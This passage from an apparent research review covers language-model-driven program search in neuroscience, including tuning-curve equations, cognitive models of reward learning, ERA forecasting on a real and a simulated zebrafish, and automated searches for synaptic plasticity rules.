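In The Transmitter, the laboratory described the equation as "in retrospect, obvious". Scientists in other fields commonly use this function, the stretched exponential, but it wasn't in use in neuroscience. The researchers already knew that a high-dimensional code required a peak that wasn't perfectly smooth. They hadn't told the model this, and it arrived at sharp peaks only because such peaks improved the fit a little.

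A person could in principle have worked backwards from the population to the tuning curves, using only the measured spectrum and some Fourier analysis. If the exponent is 4, then $2(p+1) = 4$ and $p = 1$. Supporters of the literature proposal have this kind of synthesis in mind. But it would have shown only that the curves have a corner. A triangular peak also gives an exponent of 4, so choosing between a triangle and a stretched exponential still requires the tuning curves of individual neurons.

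*AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a 2026 conference poster from University College London, also describes a possible use for the sharp peaks. In simulations, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could distinguish very similar angles with the new tuning curves but not with smooth ones, however large the weights were.

The table above suggests why. The readout has to use frequency 20 to give opposite answers for angles 9 degrees apart. With the cornered curve, the amplitude at that frequency (the square root of the variance) is about 1/80 of the amplitude at frequency 1, so the weights can compensate. With the Gaussian, it is about one 70-billionth, so even very slight noise would obscure it.

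The poster also shows, in simulation, that a model circuit called a stabilised supralinear network can turn smooth inputs into sharp outputs. In such a network, each neuron's output grows more than proportionally with its input, while inhibition keeps the activity from growing uncontrollably. A circuit of this kind could therefore produce the peaks, but finding out whether mouse V1 produces them that way would require measurements of its circuitry.

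It is also unclear how the model arrived at the stretched exponential. The laboratory's account suggests that a language model's broad knowledge lets it import such functions from other disciplines. That is plausible, but replacing a fixed 2 with an adjustable number is also a small edit that a search with no knowledge of science could find by chance. Separating the two explanations would require varying how much the model knows while keeping everything else the same.

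### CogFunSearch and rules for learning from reward

An experiment on rats came close to doing this. It was part of CogFunSearch, an adaptation of FunSearch to the study of how people and animals learn from reward. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, applied it to people, rats and fruit flies that chose repeatedly between options with changing rewards. In a simple textbook model, the learner keeps a value $Q$ for each option and updates it after receiving a reward $r$:

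$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, a reward of 1 moves a value of 0.5 up to 0.6. The language model can rewrite the form of this rule, add other variables or change how values lead to choices. A separate routine then fits numbers such as $\alpha$ to each subject. If $p_t$ is the probability that the program gave to the choice the subject actually made on trial $t$, the score over $T$ trials is

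$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

On this kind of test, the best programs beat the leading published model for each of the three species.

An earlier report on the rats alone, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), compared different prompts. The search produced better programs when the prompt described the dataset and suggested reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from reward that the textbook rule comes from. So background knowledge helped here, in contrast to Novikov's account of cap sets. But a person had to choose the right framework to suggest. Reinforcement learning was a safe choice for rats working for rewards, whereas for the cortex there are dozens of competing theories to choose from.

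The same report found that a simple neural network predicted the rats' choices significantly better than any of the discovered programs. Some people describe the programs' later results for the three species as equal to those of neural networks, while others give the networks a slight edge. A year later, many of the same researchers wrote in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) that earlier searches with language models, including CogFunSearch, had been unable to match neural networks at predicting learning behaviour.

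Their own system, DataDIVER, did match the networks overall on five datasets from people, monkeys, rats and flies, with each search running for 100,000 steps. Its best programs differed from the networks by an average of only 0.05 percentage points, which is well within chance. The programs did better on three datasets, no differently on one, and worse on the human one. The win on the monkey data was easy, since the network there did worse than even the existing hand-written model, probably because it had too little training data.

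The best-fitting programs were too long and tangled for people to learn much from. By a standard estimate, they took about 13 times as much effort to understand as the hand-written models. DataDIVER therefore runs a further search for simpler programs that keep a set share of the gain in fit. The simplest ones kept at least half of that gain and took less effort to understand than the hand-written models.

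### A surprising pattern in the human data

One of these simpler programs led to a prediction about people choosing among four options for points. When a player chooses an option, the program replaces its old value with the latest reward. Meanwhile the values of the other options drift towards the player's recent average:

$$Q_{\text{chosen}} \leftarrow r, \qquad Q_{\text{other}} \leftarrow Q_{\text{other}} + \lambda\,(\bar r - Q_{\text{other}})$$

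Suppose a player picks option A twice and gets 80 points, then 30. A is now worth 30. The 80 no longer adds to A's value, but it has raised the average $\bar r$, which increases the value of the other options. An older reward from A therefore makes the player more likely to leave A. The textbook rule predicts the opposite, because under that rule every past reward from A makes A more attractive. Kasenberg and colleagues checked the players' choices and found the pattern the program predicted.

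This was a reanalysis of existing data, so a new experiment would be more convincing. Still, the scorer didn't specifically reward this pattern, and the finding is more than a slightly better fit.

The researchers nearly missed that the update for the chosen option could be a simple replacement. When they first read the programs, it looked like the ordinary textbook rule. They saw the alternative only after a program automatically removed parts of the code and checked whether the fit got worse. The language model names variables with terms from the literature, such as "learning rate" and "q-values", which makes its programs easy to read but can also make an unfamiliar idea look familiar.

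The programs also differed a good deal between datasets. The human one learned the chosen option's value in one step, while those for rats and flies combined several processes that worked at different speeds. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest that similar-looking tasks may draw on different algorithms in the brain, but caution that a program's success doesn't guarantee it matches the brain's process. These differences suggest that behaviour in such tasks would be a poor place to look for a single cortical learning algorithm. They aren't strong evidence against one, because behaviour depends on the whole brain and flies have no cortex.

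### Better guesses, but no answer key

The clearest measurement of how much a language model's guesses improve a search comes from work on human reasoning. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles, in which a person must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They gave a language model a program that solves the puzzle and one person's wrong answer, and asked for small edits that would make the program produce that answer. They then ran the edited program to check whether it did.

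On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, this method reproduced 52.5% of the wrong answers, while an exhaustive search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced 25.8%. The language model did better partly because it could change several lines at once. But it was evidently also good at guessing which changes to try, since with only 15 suggestions per answer it found 89% of the programs that the exhaustive search had found.

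The search had help that a theorist of the cortex wouldn't have, because it started from a correct program and the successful edits changed about three lines on average. Even then, two different programs explained the typical reproduced answer equally well. This is underdetermination, where several theories fit the same evidence, and rerunning the programs can't resolve it.

Tests on known equations show that a search can also miss part of an equation. In one example from *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the data came from an equation for an oscillating object whose spring gradually stiffens. Two of the search systems recovered every term. A third, LLM-SR, found the outside push and the main spring forces but left out the stiffening. The researchers could compare each result with the true equation. Nobody can do this for a mouse neuron, so the only protection is to test the equation on something the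 search didn't use, as Harris's group did with the population code.

In these studies, the language model's knowledge helped it propose candidates, which were kept or rejected based on the data. For Harris's problem, a model relying only on published tuning curves would probably have reached the wrong answer, since the standard equation was smooth. The recordings reliably showed sharp peaks, but no paper had reported them because nobody had noticed them.

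The new equation also has nothing to do with learning as it stands. For each neuron, the preferred angle $\varphi$, the width $\sigma$ and the sharpness $p$ are fixed numbers. A theory of learning would have to explain how they come about and how experience changes them:

$$(\varphi, \sigma, p)_{t+1} = g\bigl((\varphi, \sigma, p)_t,\ \text{experience}_t\bigr)$$

The recordings give no information about $g$. Many plasticity rules might lead to the same sharp peaks, and some of the tuning may not come from visual experience, since mice already have neurons tuned to particular angles when their eyes first open. But the equation can be used to test a candidate cortical learning algorithm. If the algorithm is trained on what a mouse sees, its artificial V1 neurons should end up with a $p$ near 1. If it reliably produces smooth Gaussian peaks instead, it is missing something.

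## A simulated zebrafish as a test of whether the search finds the mechanism

Harris's laboratory had no known mechanism to check its mouse results against, but researchers at Google have since run a similar search on a simulated fish whose neural circuit they knew completely. The search produced a model that made nearly perfect predictions but had the wrong wiring. It produced the right wiring only when the researchers specified, among other things, which neurons were connected.

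### Forecasting the activity of a real fish's brain

The search system is called Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) applies program search to many kinds of scientific software. *Nature* published the work on 19 May 2026, according to a Google blog post from that day, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026).

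Users can add ideas from published papers to ERA's prompt, so its results also bear on synthesis. One task was to merge single-cell measurements of gene activity from different laboratories while removing differences caused only by how each batch was processed. The best program combined a published method that corrects for overall differences between batches with another that matches each cell to similar cells in every batch. It scored 14% higher than the best published method. Aygün and colleagues then had ERA combine 11 methods in all 55 possible pairs. Of these combinations, 24 beat both of the methods they combined, and 29 beat every published method on the leaderboard, compared with only 1 of 12 ideas from Co-Scientist. Combining published ideas evidently works well when a computer can run and score each combination within minutes.

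ERA's neuroscience task came from *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from recordings of 71,721 neurons throughout the brain of a larval zebrafish six days after fertilisation. The larva is transparent, and its neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium flows into an active cell. Over two hours, the researchers showed the fish nine kinds of visual display and scanned its brain about every 0.9 seconds. They later imaged the same brain with an electron microscope to reconstruct the connections between its neurons.

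The task is to predict the next 32 scans, about half a minute of activity. If $a_{h,n}$ is the activity of neuron $n$ at step $h$ and $\hat a_{h,n}$ is the prediction, the average error over $N$ neurons and $H$ steps is

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{NH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\hat a_{h,n} - a_{h,n}\right|$$

Given only the four preceding scans, ERA's best program had a lower error than every model in the original comparison, except when predicting a single step ahead. A separate search aimed at that one step produced a program that had the lowest error there too. ERA's two programs each trained in under two hours on a single chip, while the previous best model, which worked directly on the three-dimensional video of the brain, needed 36 hours on 16 much faster ones.

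Neither program is a model of the fish's circuit. The main one calculates a summary of the whole brain's state and combines it with a learned description of each neuron. Aygün and colleagues also asked ERA to use a simulator of realistic neurons. The winning program in that search simulated every neuron separately with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the standard description of how a nerve cell produces electrical signals. It didn't reconstruct the circuit either, because it used a learned correction in place of the connections between neurons. Using biological equations also made the predictions worse. The program did about as well as the simpler forecasting methods and worse than the video model.

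### Accurate predictions from a wrong circuit

A small example shows why a low error can't settle what the circuit is. Suppose neuron A follows the brightness of a light, $s$, and neuron B follows the same light one step later:

$$A_t = s_t, \qquad B_t = s_{t-1}$$

Then $B_t = A_{t-1}$ at every step, so a model in which A drives B predicts B perfectly, although the two neurons aren't connected. If an experimenter silenced A, the model would wrongly predict that B falls silent too. A recording without such an intervention fits this model and the true circuit equally well.

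The real recording is also small compared with the number of possible circuits. Its 71,721 neurons could have about 5.1 billion one-way connections, but its 7,879 time points provide only about 565 million measurements, or one for every nine possible connections. Calcium is only an indirect sign of a neuron's activity, and a signal can pass through many neurons in the 0.9 seconds between scans. ZAPBench can therefore rank models, but nobody can tell how far the best one is from the truth.

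Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, raised this problem before language models could write such programs. They pointed out that even with the huge datasets neuroscientists hope for, there would be no way to check whether an algorithm's findings were correct. So they applied popular neuroscience methods to a classic computer chip, because engineers know exactly how it works. The methods did not recover the chip's logic. For instance, disabling transistors one at a time revealed some that only a single video game needed, such as Donkey Kong, but it would be wrong to conclude that those transistors' function was specific to that game.

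A chip is not much like a brain, so the methods may work better on real neurons. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) therefore uses a test case closer to an animal, a simulated zebrafish. The paper also cites a 2023 study by Han, Poggio and Cheung, which tested models against artificial neural networks whose workings were known and found that a model can predict a network well without working in the same way.

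### A fish whose circuit is known

The simulation, simZFish, is an open-source model of a larval zebrafish with two cameras for eyes and a jointed body that swims in simulated water. It reproduces the optomotor response, an innate reflex in which a fish swims along with a moving scene to hold its position. In the tests, striped patterns drifted beneath the fish.

The part of the circuit that the search had to model contains 36 units. Eight are in the early pretectum, a visual area that receives signals about motion from the eyes. They feed 24 units in the late pretectum, which respond to particular combinations of motion in the two eyes. These in turn feed four command units, which control how vigorously the fish swims and which way it turns. An early pretectal unit with activity $h$ follows the rule

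$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1} + \alpha\, s_t$$

where $s_t$ is its drive from the eyes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rate $\alpha$ is 0.01 at rest and 0.002 during a burst of swimming, so the motion that the fish itself causes has less effect. The late pretectal units have no memory of their own. Their activity depends only on what the early ones are doing at that moment.

Lueckmann and colleagues simulated four patterns of moving stripes: outward for both eyes, inward for both, and two mixtures. They recorded 400,000 samples one millisecond apart, which is less than seven minutes of simulated time. They used three of the patterns for the search, with 70% of each recording for training, 10% for scoring candidates and 20% for the final test. They reserved the fourth to test how well the models generalized to a new pattern.

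Each model had to predict 256 steps, using its own prediction at one step as the starting point for the next. It also received the sensory drive and a signal indicating whether the fish was swimming. It needed the swimming signal because the fish starts swimming partly at random, so no model could have predicted the exact moment.

### Why the true circuit can lose to a naive guess

The researchers first tested the true circuit. Its error was close to the limit of the computer's precision when they included the sensory drive. When they set the drive to zero and supplied only past activity, the true circuit did worse than a baseline that repeats the last observed value.

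This makes sense given the rule for the early pretectum. Without drive, a unit loses 1% of its activity at each step while the fish is resting, so after 256 steps the fraction left is

$$0.99^{256} \approx 0.076$$

Suppose steady stripes are holding a unit's activity at 0.5. The naive guess that it will stay at 0.5 is exactly right. The true circuit's equations are correct, but without the stripes as input, they predict that the activity will fall to about 0.04, as it would in the dark.

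A search scored on history alone would therefore reject the right answer and keep a worthless one. Lueckmann and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse in real recordings, because a living fish also smells, hears and feels things that nobody records. Someone assembling a cortical learning algorithm from published findings could make the same mistake. A correct plasticity rule might fail in a simulation just because a signal it needs is missing, so a bad score is weak evidence against any single part.

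Two of the standard forecasting methods improved when they received the sensory drive. A third hardly improved, because it applies the same formula to every neuron and the same stripes excite some neurons and inhibit others.

### Choosing which program to edit

Lueckmann and colleagues used ERA with Gemini 3 Flash as the language model. The search starts with a program that predicts no change. The language model edits it, and the new version becomes available for further editing, so the programs form a branching tree. If the search always edited the current leader, it could get stuck improving a poor design. ERA therefore picks the program $u$ with the highest value of

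$$R(u) + \frac{c}{n}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{V_{\text{total}}}}{1+V(u)}$$

Here $R(u)$ is the rank of program $u$, scaled from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and $n$ is the number of programs so far. $V(u)$ counts the programs in $u$'s branch, including $u$ itself, and $V_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of these counts over the whole tree. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected programs.

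Suppose there are 100 programs, with $V_{\text{total}} = 400$ and $c = 1$, the value Aygün and colleagues settled on. A leader whose branch already has 19 programs scores $1 + 0.01 = 1.01$. The ninth-best program, if it hasn't been edited yet, scores about $0.92 + 0.10 = 1.02$, so the search tries it next. The bonus is too small to get a program far down the ranking chosen.

Each search could produce up to 500 programs, each trained for up to 12 hours. The score was a program's prediction error on the three familiar patterns, and it included no comparison with the true wiring.

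Afterwards, the researchers compared the programs with the true circuit in two ways. To measure the effective connectivity, they calculated how much a slight change in unit $j$ would alter unit $i$ one step later:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial a_i(t+1)}{\partial a_j(t)}$$

A positive value means that $j$ excites $i$, and a negative value means that $j$ inhibits it. They averaged the results over 11 levels of activity, from all units off to all units fully on, with no sensory drive. The connectivity error combines the mistakes in all 36 × 36 entries:

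$$L_J = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(J_{ij}^{\text{model}} - J_{ij}^{\text{true}}\right)^2}$$

The other comparison, the impulse response, tests how activity dies away. The researchers switched on one unit, or all of them at once, and let the model run for 256 steps without sensory drive. They did this with the swimming signal off and again with it on, and averaged the difference between the model's response and the true circuit's.

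### The best predictor had the wrong wiring

The researchers ran one search with no information about the circuit and another with hints about its structure. The unconstrained winner, the program numbered 422, beat the standard forecasting methods by almost a factor of ten on familiar patterns, averaged over how far ahead it was predicting. The results for both searches were:

| Error (lower is better) | Winner, no hints | Winner, with hints | Median of top 50, no hints | Median of top 50, with hints |
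|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, familiar patterns | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| Prediction, new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 | 0.00833 | 0.00030 |
| Connectivity | 8.33 | 0.26 | 7.58 | 0.34 |
| Impulse response, resting | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Impulse response, swimming | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

On the new pattern, the unconstrained winner's average error was 14% of the full range of activity, nearly 3,000 times its error on familiar patterns. The winner with hints also got worse, but its error stayed below 0.03% of the range. Its connectivity error was more than 30 times smaller than the unconstrained winner's, and its impulse-response errors were more than 5 times smaller.

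The unconstrained program had mostly missed the connections from the early to the late pretectum. Instead, it included connections among the late pretectal units, which don't influence one another in the true circuit. This could have happened because its code calculates each unit's next value partly from its previous value, as if all 36 units had a memory. Activity in this circuit changes little from one millisecond to the next, so the previous value is a very good predictor, and the program can do well without capturing how the visual input produces the activity. This approach was no longer good enough when the stripes moved in a new combination.

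The prompt had stated that the test would include unseen patterns and that the language model had to capture "the underlying causal rules, not memorize training sequences". But the search kept whatever scored well, and the score measured only error on familiar patterns. Because instructions in a prompt are a poor substitute for scoring, the scorer itself has to test what the researchers care about.

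The unconstrained winner's error on the new pattern was about 17 times the median of the top 50 programs in its search, so such programs typically generalise better than the winner did. But their median connectivity error was 7.58, almost as high as the winner's, and half of the 50 fell between 7.55 and 7.73. Many of them did moderately well on the new pattern and still had the wiring wrong. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend performance on new stimuli as the main measure for real recordings, where nobody can check the wiring. It is a better guide than performance on familiar stimuli, but these figures suggest that one new stimulus is a fairly weak test of whether a search has found the mechanism.

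### What the hints contained

The hints gave which early pretectal units connect to which late ones, but not whether each connection excites or inhibits, or how strong it is. They listed about 120 of the 192 possible connections between the two groups as present. If each can be excitatory or inhibitory, there are around $2^{120}$, or $10^{36}$, combinations of signs. The winning program got both the pattern of signs and the relative strengths right.

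The language model wrote the form of the program, but the connection strengths started from random values and came from fitting the simulated recordings, so the model could not have copied them from a published description of simZFish.

This is the most encouraging result so far for using published findings to find a neural mechanism. Anatomists often know that two groups of cells are connected without knowing what the connection does. Such a fact is far from a working model, but here it helped the search avoid programs that predicted well for the wrong reasons. The search arrived at the wrong circuit when it had only the recordings, and the anatomy by itself left an enormous number of possibilities. A language model could help in the same way by collecting reliable anatomical facts from thousands of papers, even if none of the papers came close to stating the mechanism.

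The possible benefit is larger in a real brain. Suppose each neuron in the ZAPBench fish receives input from 100 others (an invented number). A complete wiring diagram would then reduce the 5.1 billion possible connections to about 7 million actual ones. The recording would provide nearly 80 measurements for each of these, compared with one for every nine possible connections without the diagram. In February 2026, Lueckmann and colleagues described the release of this fish's wiring diagram as upcoming, so researchers may soon be able to try this.

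However, the hints in the simulation included more than a list of connections. They also specified that the late pretectal units don't depend on their own past, which visual signal drives each early unit, and that swimming changes how the early units update. An electron microscope can show which cells touch, but it wouldn't directly reveal all of this. The study compares the full set of hints with no hints, so it isn't clear how much the list of connections would have helped on its own. The hint that the late units have no memory may have been the most valuable, because it ruled out the shortcut that the unconstrained winner had used.

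The list was also free of errors. Anatomical papers disagree, and a language model summarising them may drop the conditions under which a finding holds, as the work on overgeneralised summaries showed. A list that wrongly marked a connection as absent could be worse than no hint, because the winning program had no way to restore it.

Aygün and colleagues later described this result as the system autonomously discovering the true mechanisms. That overstates the result a little, given how much the researchers supplied. The winning program also doesn't contain the original equations. The true circuit updates an early pretectal unit with one short formula, while the program uses a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. The program recovered the signs, the approximate strengths and the way activity fades. That is a real form of mechanism recovery, but a theorist would still have to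 find the simple rule inside the network.

### A small reflex circuit that never learns

The simulated fish was a very favourable case. The researchers could record every unit each millisecond, without measurement noise. With 36 units, the connectivity table has only 1,296 entries, and the simulation supplied about 11,000 measurements for each. Lueckmann and colleagues chose these conditions to find out whether the method could recover a mechanism at all, and they leave noisy or partial recordings to future work. If an unconstrained search goes wrong even with data this good, it would be unwise to trust one on recordings from the cortex just because its predictions are accurate. The success with hints is harder to extend to the cortex, since nobody knows how quickly it would decline with noise, unseen neurons or errors in the wiring diagram.

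The circuit also doesn't learn, because the optomotor response is innate and the simulated connection strengths stay fixed throughout the recording. The search recovered how activity flows through a finished circuit, so even a perfect model of these 36 units, like the equation for visual neurons, would contain no information about learning. A comparable test for learning would be to simulate a network whose synapses change according to a known plasticity rule, then see whether a search can recover the rule from the network's activity.

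## Automated search for synaptic learning rules

The second half of the proposal to assemble a cortical learning algorithm is to write many candidate learning procedures as programs, run them in parallel and keep the ones that work. Researchers have done this with plasticity rules for several years, mostly without language models. They have found thousands of rules that keep a simulated network stable and even give it a simple memory, but the tests used so far can't show which one, if any, the brain uses.

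### What a plasticity rule does to one synapse

With a decay term added, Hebb's rule becomes

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y - \lambda\,w$$

The new term removes a fixed fraction $\lambda$ of the connection's strength at every step. Suppose the connection's strength is 0.5, the activities are $x = 1$ and $y = 0.8$, and the settings are $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.02$. The connection gains 0.08 and loses 0.01, so its new strength is 0.57. If both neurons had been silent, it would have dropped to 0.49.

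Decay alone doesn't stabilize Hebb's rule in a neuron with a single input. Each step now multiplies the connection by $1 + \eta x^2 - \lambda$, which is 1.08 with these settings, so the connection still grows without limit. It would shrink toward zero if $\lambda$ were above 0.1, and hold steady only if $\lambda$ were exactly 0.1.

Some models control the effects of synaptic growth outside the learning rule. *Simulated Language Acquisition in a Biologically Realistic Model of the Brain* (2025) multiplies a connection's strength by 1.05 whenever its two neurons fire one after the other, so the strength doubles after about 14 times. But only a fixed number of neurons in each area, those with the largest input, can fire at any moment, so strong connections can't make the whole area fire. Someone who copied the learning rule without this limit would get a network that behaves differently.

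### Twenty-four numbers and fifteen tests

Tim Vogels's group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, with colleagues elsewhere, built the main search method. Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference*, searched for rules in networks whose neurons communicate by brief pulses, or spikes. Each connection follows

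$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \eta\,\bigl[\,S_{\text{pre}}\,(\alpha + \kappa\,x_{\text{post}}) + S_{\text{post}}\,(\beta + \gamma\,x_{\text{pre}})\,\bigr]$$

Here $S_{\text{pre}}$ and $S_{\text{post}}$ mark the spikes of the sending and receiving neurons. Each neuron also has a trace, $x_{\text{pre}}$ or $x_{\text{post}}$, that jumps by 1 when the neuron fires and then fades. So a spike from the sending neuron changes the connection by a fixed amount $\alpha$, plus an amount that depends on how recently the receiving neuron fired.

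The familiar timing effect appears when $\alpha = \beta = -0.1$, $\gamma = 1$, $\kappa = -1$ and both traces fade with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the change is $\eta(-0.1 - 0.1 + e^{-0.5}) \approx 0.41\eta$. If they fire in the opposite order, it is about $-0.81\eta$.

The simulated network had 4,096 excitatory and 1,024 inhibitory neurons. Each of the four connection types (excitatory to excitatory, excitatory to inhibitory and so on) had its own version of the rule. Each version had six adjustable numbers (the four above and the two time constants), making 24 in all.

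The researchers used 15 measurements to check that the neurons fired at between 1 and 50 spikes per second on average, that the connections didn't drift quickly or pile up at their limits, that individual neurons fired irregularly, and that the neurons didn't fire in step. Recordings from real cortex look roughly like this, but the researchers did not ask the network to learn anything.

None of 10,000 randomly chosen sets of rules met every criterion. The researchers then trained a neural network on the finished simulations to estimate which settings produce acceptable firing rates. They drew new rules from those settings, simulated them, added the next criterion and repeated the process. By the end, more than half of the rules they drew met every criterion. The search took about 200,000 simulations, compared with an estimated 100 million for random sampling.

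This result bears on the earlier disagreement about whether a search for the brain's algorithm would show any progress before the last part was found. For stability at least, it did, because a rule that met the first criterion was a useful starting point for finding one that met the second.

Some networks also passed one test of irregular firing because a few neurons fired at unrealistically high rates, so the researchers used several measurements for each property they cared about. The simulations lasted two minutes. When the researchers extended them to 20 minutes for 10,000 rules that had passed, only about a quarter still passed. The rest failed mostly because connections from inhibitory neurons had drifted.

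In a second search, a small neural network replaced the formula. It could also use the connection's current strength, the receiving neuron's voltage and the activity of neighbouring synapses. The researchers included these factors because experiments or theory had linked them to plasticity, and they took the acceptable ranges for the tests from earlier studies. A language model could plausibly help with this part, since it mostly requires collecting published facts. The second search also found thousands of acceptable rules.

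### Memory as a by-product of stability

The group's later preprint, *Memory by a thousand rules* (Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues, 2025), reports thousands of sets of four rules, again selected only for keeping the network stable. Nearly all the networks could also detect novelty, responding differently to new stimuli than to familiar ones. Most of the rules were unstable on their own, so testing one type of synapse at a time would have rejected rules that work well together.

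*Memory by accident*, a 2025 conference paper, explains why memory arises so easily. Many different sets of connection strengths keep a network stable, and the set it settles into depends on its experience.

A neuron with two inputs, A and B, is enough to show this. Suppose a rule adjusts both connections until the neuron's activity is 1, and changes the connection from the more active input more. When both inputs are at level 1, any two strengths that add up to 1 will do, say 0.5 each. If A rises to level 2, the neuron's activity jumps to 1.5, and the rule weakens the connections to 0.3 and 0.4. When A returns to level 1, the activity is too low, so the rule raises both connections equally, to 0.45 and 0.55. The neuron's activity is 1 again, but a second rise in A would now increase it to 1.45, while the same rise in B would increase it to 1.55. The neuron responds more strongly to the input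 that hasn't risen before, although nobody designed the rule to store memories.

*Memory as a byproduct of stability through hysteresis* (Confavreux, 2025) reports that such traces lasted from seconds to hours in the spiking networks, depending on the rule.

For the literature proposal, this suggests that researchers may not need to get every biological detail right before a simulated network does something useful. But it also means that if a candidate shows simple memory, such as recognising a repeated stimulus, that is little evidence that it could learn to see or plan. Many rules passed partly because the tests were easy, and harder tests would presumably leave fewer.

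### Different rules that do the same job

Other searches have run into the same problem. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2020), in *Evolving to learn*, evolved plasticity rules as short, human-readable formulas. They found new ways to learn from rewards, and several timing rules that had different formulas but did the same job. *Discovering heterogeneous synaptic plasticity rules via large-scale neural evolution* searched a much larger family of rules, with more than 2,600 adjustable numbers per rule, and tested them on visual tasks. Again, very different formulas led to similar behaviour.

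In *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules* (2025), Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues ran a search twice from the same starting point, with the same task and the same six-parameter formula. The task was to respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. The search was partly random, and the two runs produced rules that reacted differently to the same pairs of spikes.

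Some of this variety may exist in real brains. *Degeneracy in hippocampal physiology and plasticity* argues that the hippocampus can reach very similar levels of learning through different forms of plasticity, and that the mechanism may vary between animals and even between trials. If that also holds in the cortex, the literature proposal is wrong, at least at the level of individual synapses, to assume that every animal uses the same procedure. Papers that seem to contradict each other might then all be correct.

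Underdetermination is a bigger problem for neuroscience than for building AGI, because an engineer might reasonably not care which rule the brain uses if another works equally well. So far, though, the rules are equivalent only on easy tasks, and two rules that both detect a familiar stimulus could differ enormously in what they can learn over a year.

### Learning algorithms selected for performance

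Google DeepMind has gone furthest with searches that ignore the brain and score rules only by their results. One such search, published in *Nature* by Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), produced a reinforcement learning rule called DiscoRL. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what a program should predict, such as the future reward from an action, and write the equation it uses to improve. In DiscoRL, a neural network called the meta-network replaces that equation. The program also makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance.

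The meta-network starts from random settings, so its first instructions are useless. Many programs use it at the same time, each learning in its own environment. The researchers then calculate how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the programs' performance, adjust the meta-network to improve that performance, and repeat. A 2020 forerunner, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used this approach to find a whole update rule, including what to predict.

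The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. The researchers tested it unchanged on two other collections of environments, ProcGen and DMLab-30. The second version, Disco103, came from training on all three collections. The researchers also tested both versions on three games not used in the search, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or were competitive with the best existing methods, and the rule improved as they added more varied environments. Some of the rule's extra predictions concerned large rewards in the near future.

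So a machine can find a learning algorithm that rivals the best human designs, on tasks much harder than recognising a repeated stimulus. But Oh and colleagues selected the algorithm for performance, not for likeness to the brain. Their search also didn't address how the cortex changes its synapses in order to learn, which is one of the hardest questions about it. The meta-network specifies what each program should try to improve, but the program still changes its weights by backpropagation, and sceptics of the literature proposal doubt that neurons use backpropagation.

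### What language models have contributed

Most of these searches did not use language models. CogFunSearch and DataDIVER, the searches on choice behaviour, used them to write update rules, but those rules describe the choices of whole animals, not the changes at a synapse. Apparently, no one has yet published a case of a language model proposing a brain-inspired or backpropagation-free learning rule that beat a strong baseline on a large task.

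Two recent projects come close to using language models to search for synaptic learning rules. Google DeepMind used its program-search system, AlphaEvolve, to find new learning algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, a summary of that work, describes one called VAD-CFR, from a family of methods that improve a strategy by tracking how much better the alternatives would have done. VAD-CFR adjusts the weight given to old results according to how unstable recent ones are. It beat the leading hand-designed methods, but it isn't modelled on the brain. *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures* (2026) uses spiking networks, but its language model guides a search over network architectures rather than plasticity rules.

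A language model may not be needed to find simple rules. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) points out that many classical rules are low-order polynomials of quantities available at the synapse. Its method lists the possible terms automatically, without using the literature, and learns a coefficient for each. With three quantities ($x$, $y$ and $w$) and at most three multiplied together, there are only 19 terms, which can be combined to give both Hebb's rule with decay and Oja's rule.

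Reading the literature would matter more for what the list leaves out, such as which other signals reach the synapse, how late they can arrive and still have an effect, and which cells have which rule. It is hard to judge whether a language model would search that larger space better than other methods. Automated discovery is more advanced in reinforcement learning, but even there, *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

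### Scoring a rule by measurements of synapses

If generating candidate rules takes little computation, the result of the search depends mostly on how it scores them. One way to score a rule is to compare it with measurements of real synapses. In the classic experiment, researchers make two connected neurons fire in pairs at various delays and record how much the connection changes. Confavreux and colleagues simulated this experiment in 2023 and found that rules that gave almost identical results in it could produce completely different network activity.

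Their formula shows how this can happen. If the sending neuron fires first and the receiving neuron fires after a delay $\Delta$, the total change, leaving out $\eta$, is

$$\alpha + \beta + \gamma\,e^{-\Delta/\tau_{\text{pre}}}$$

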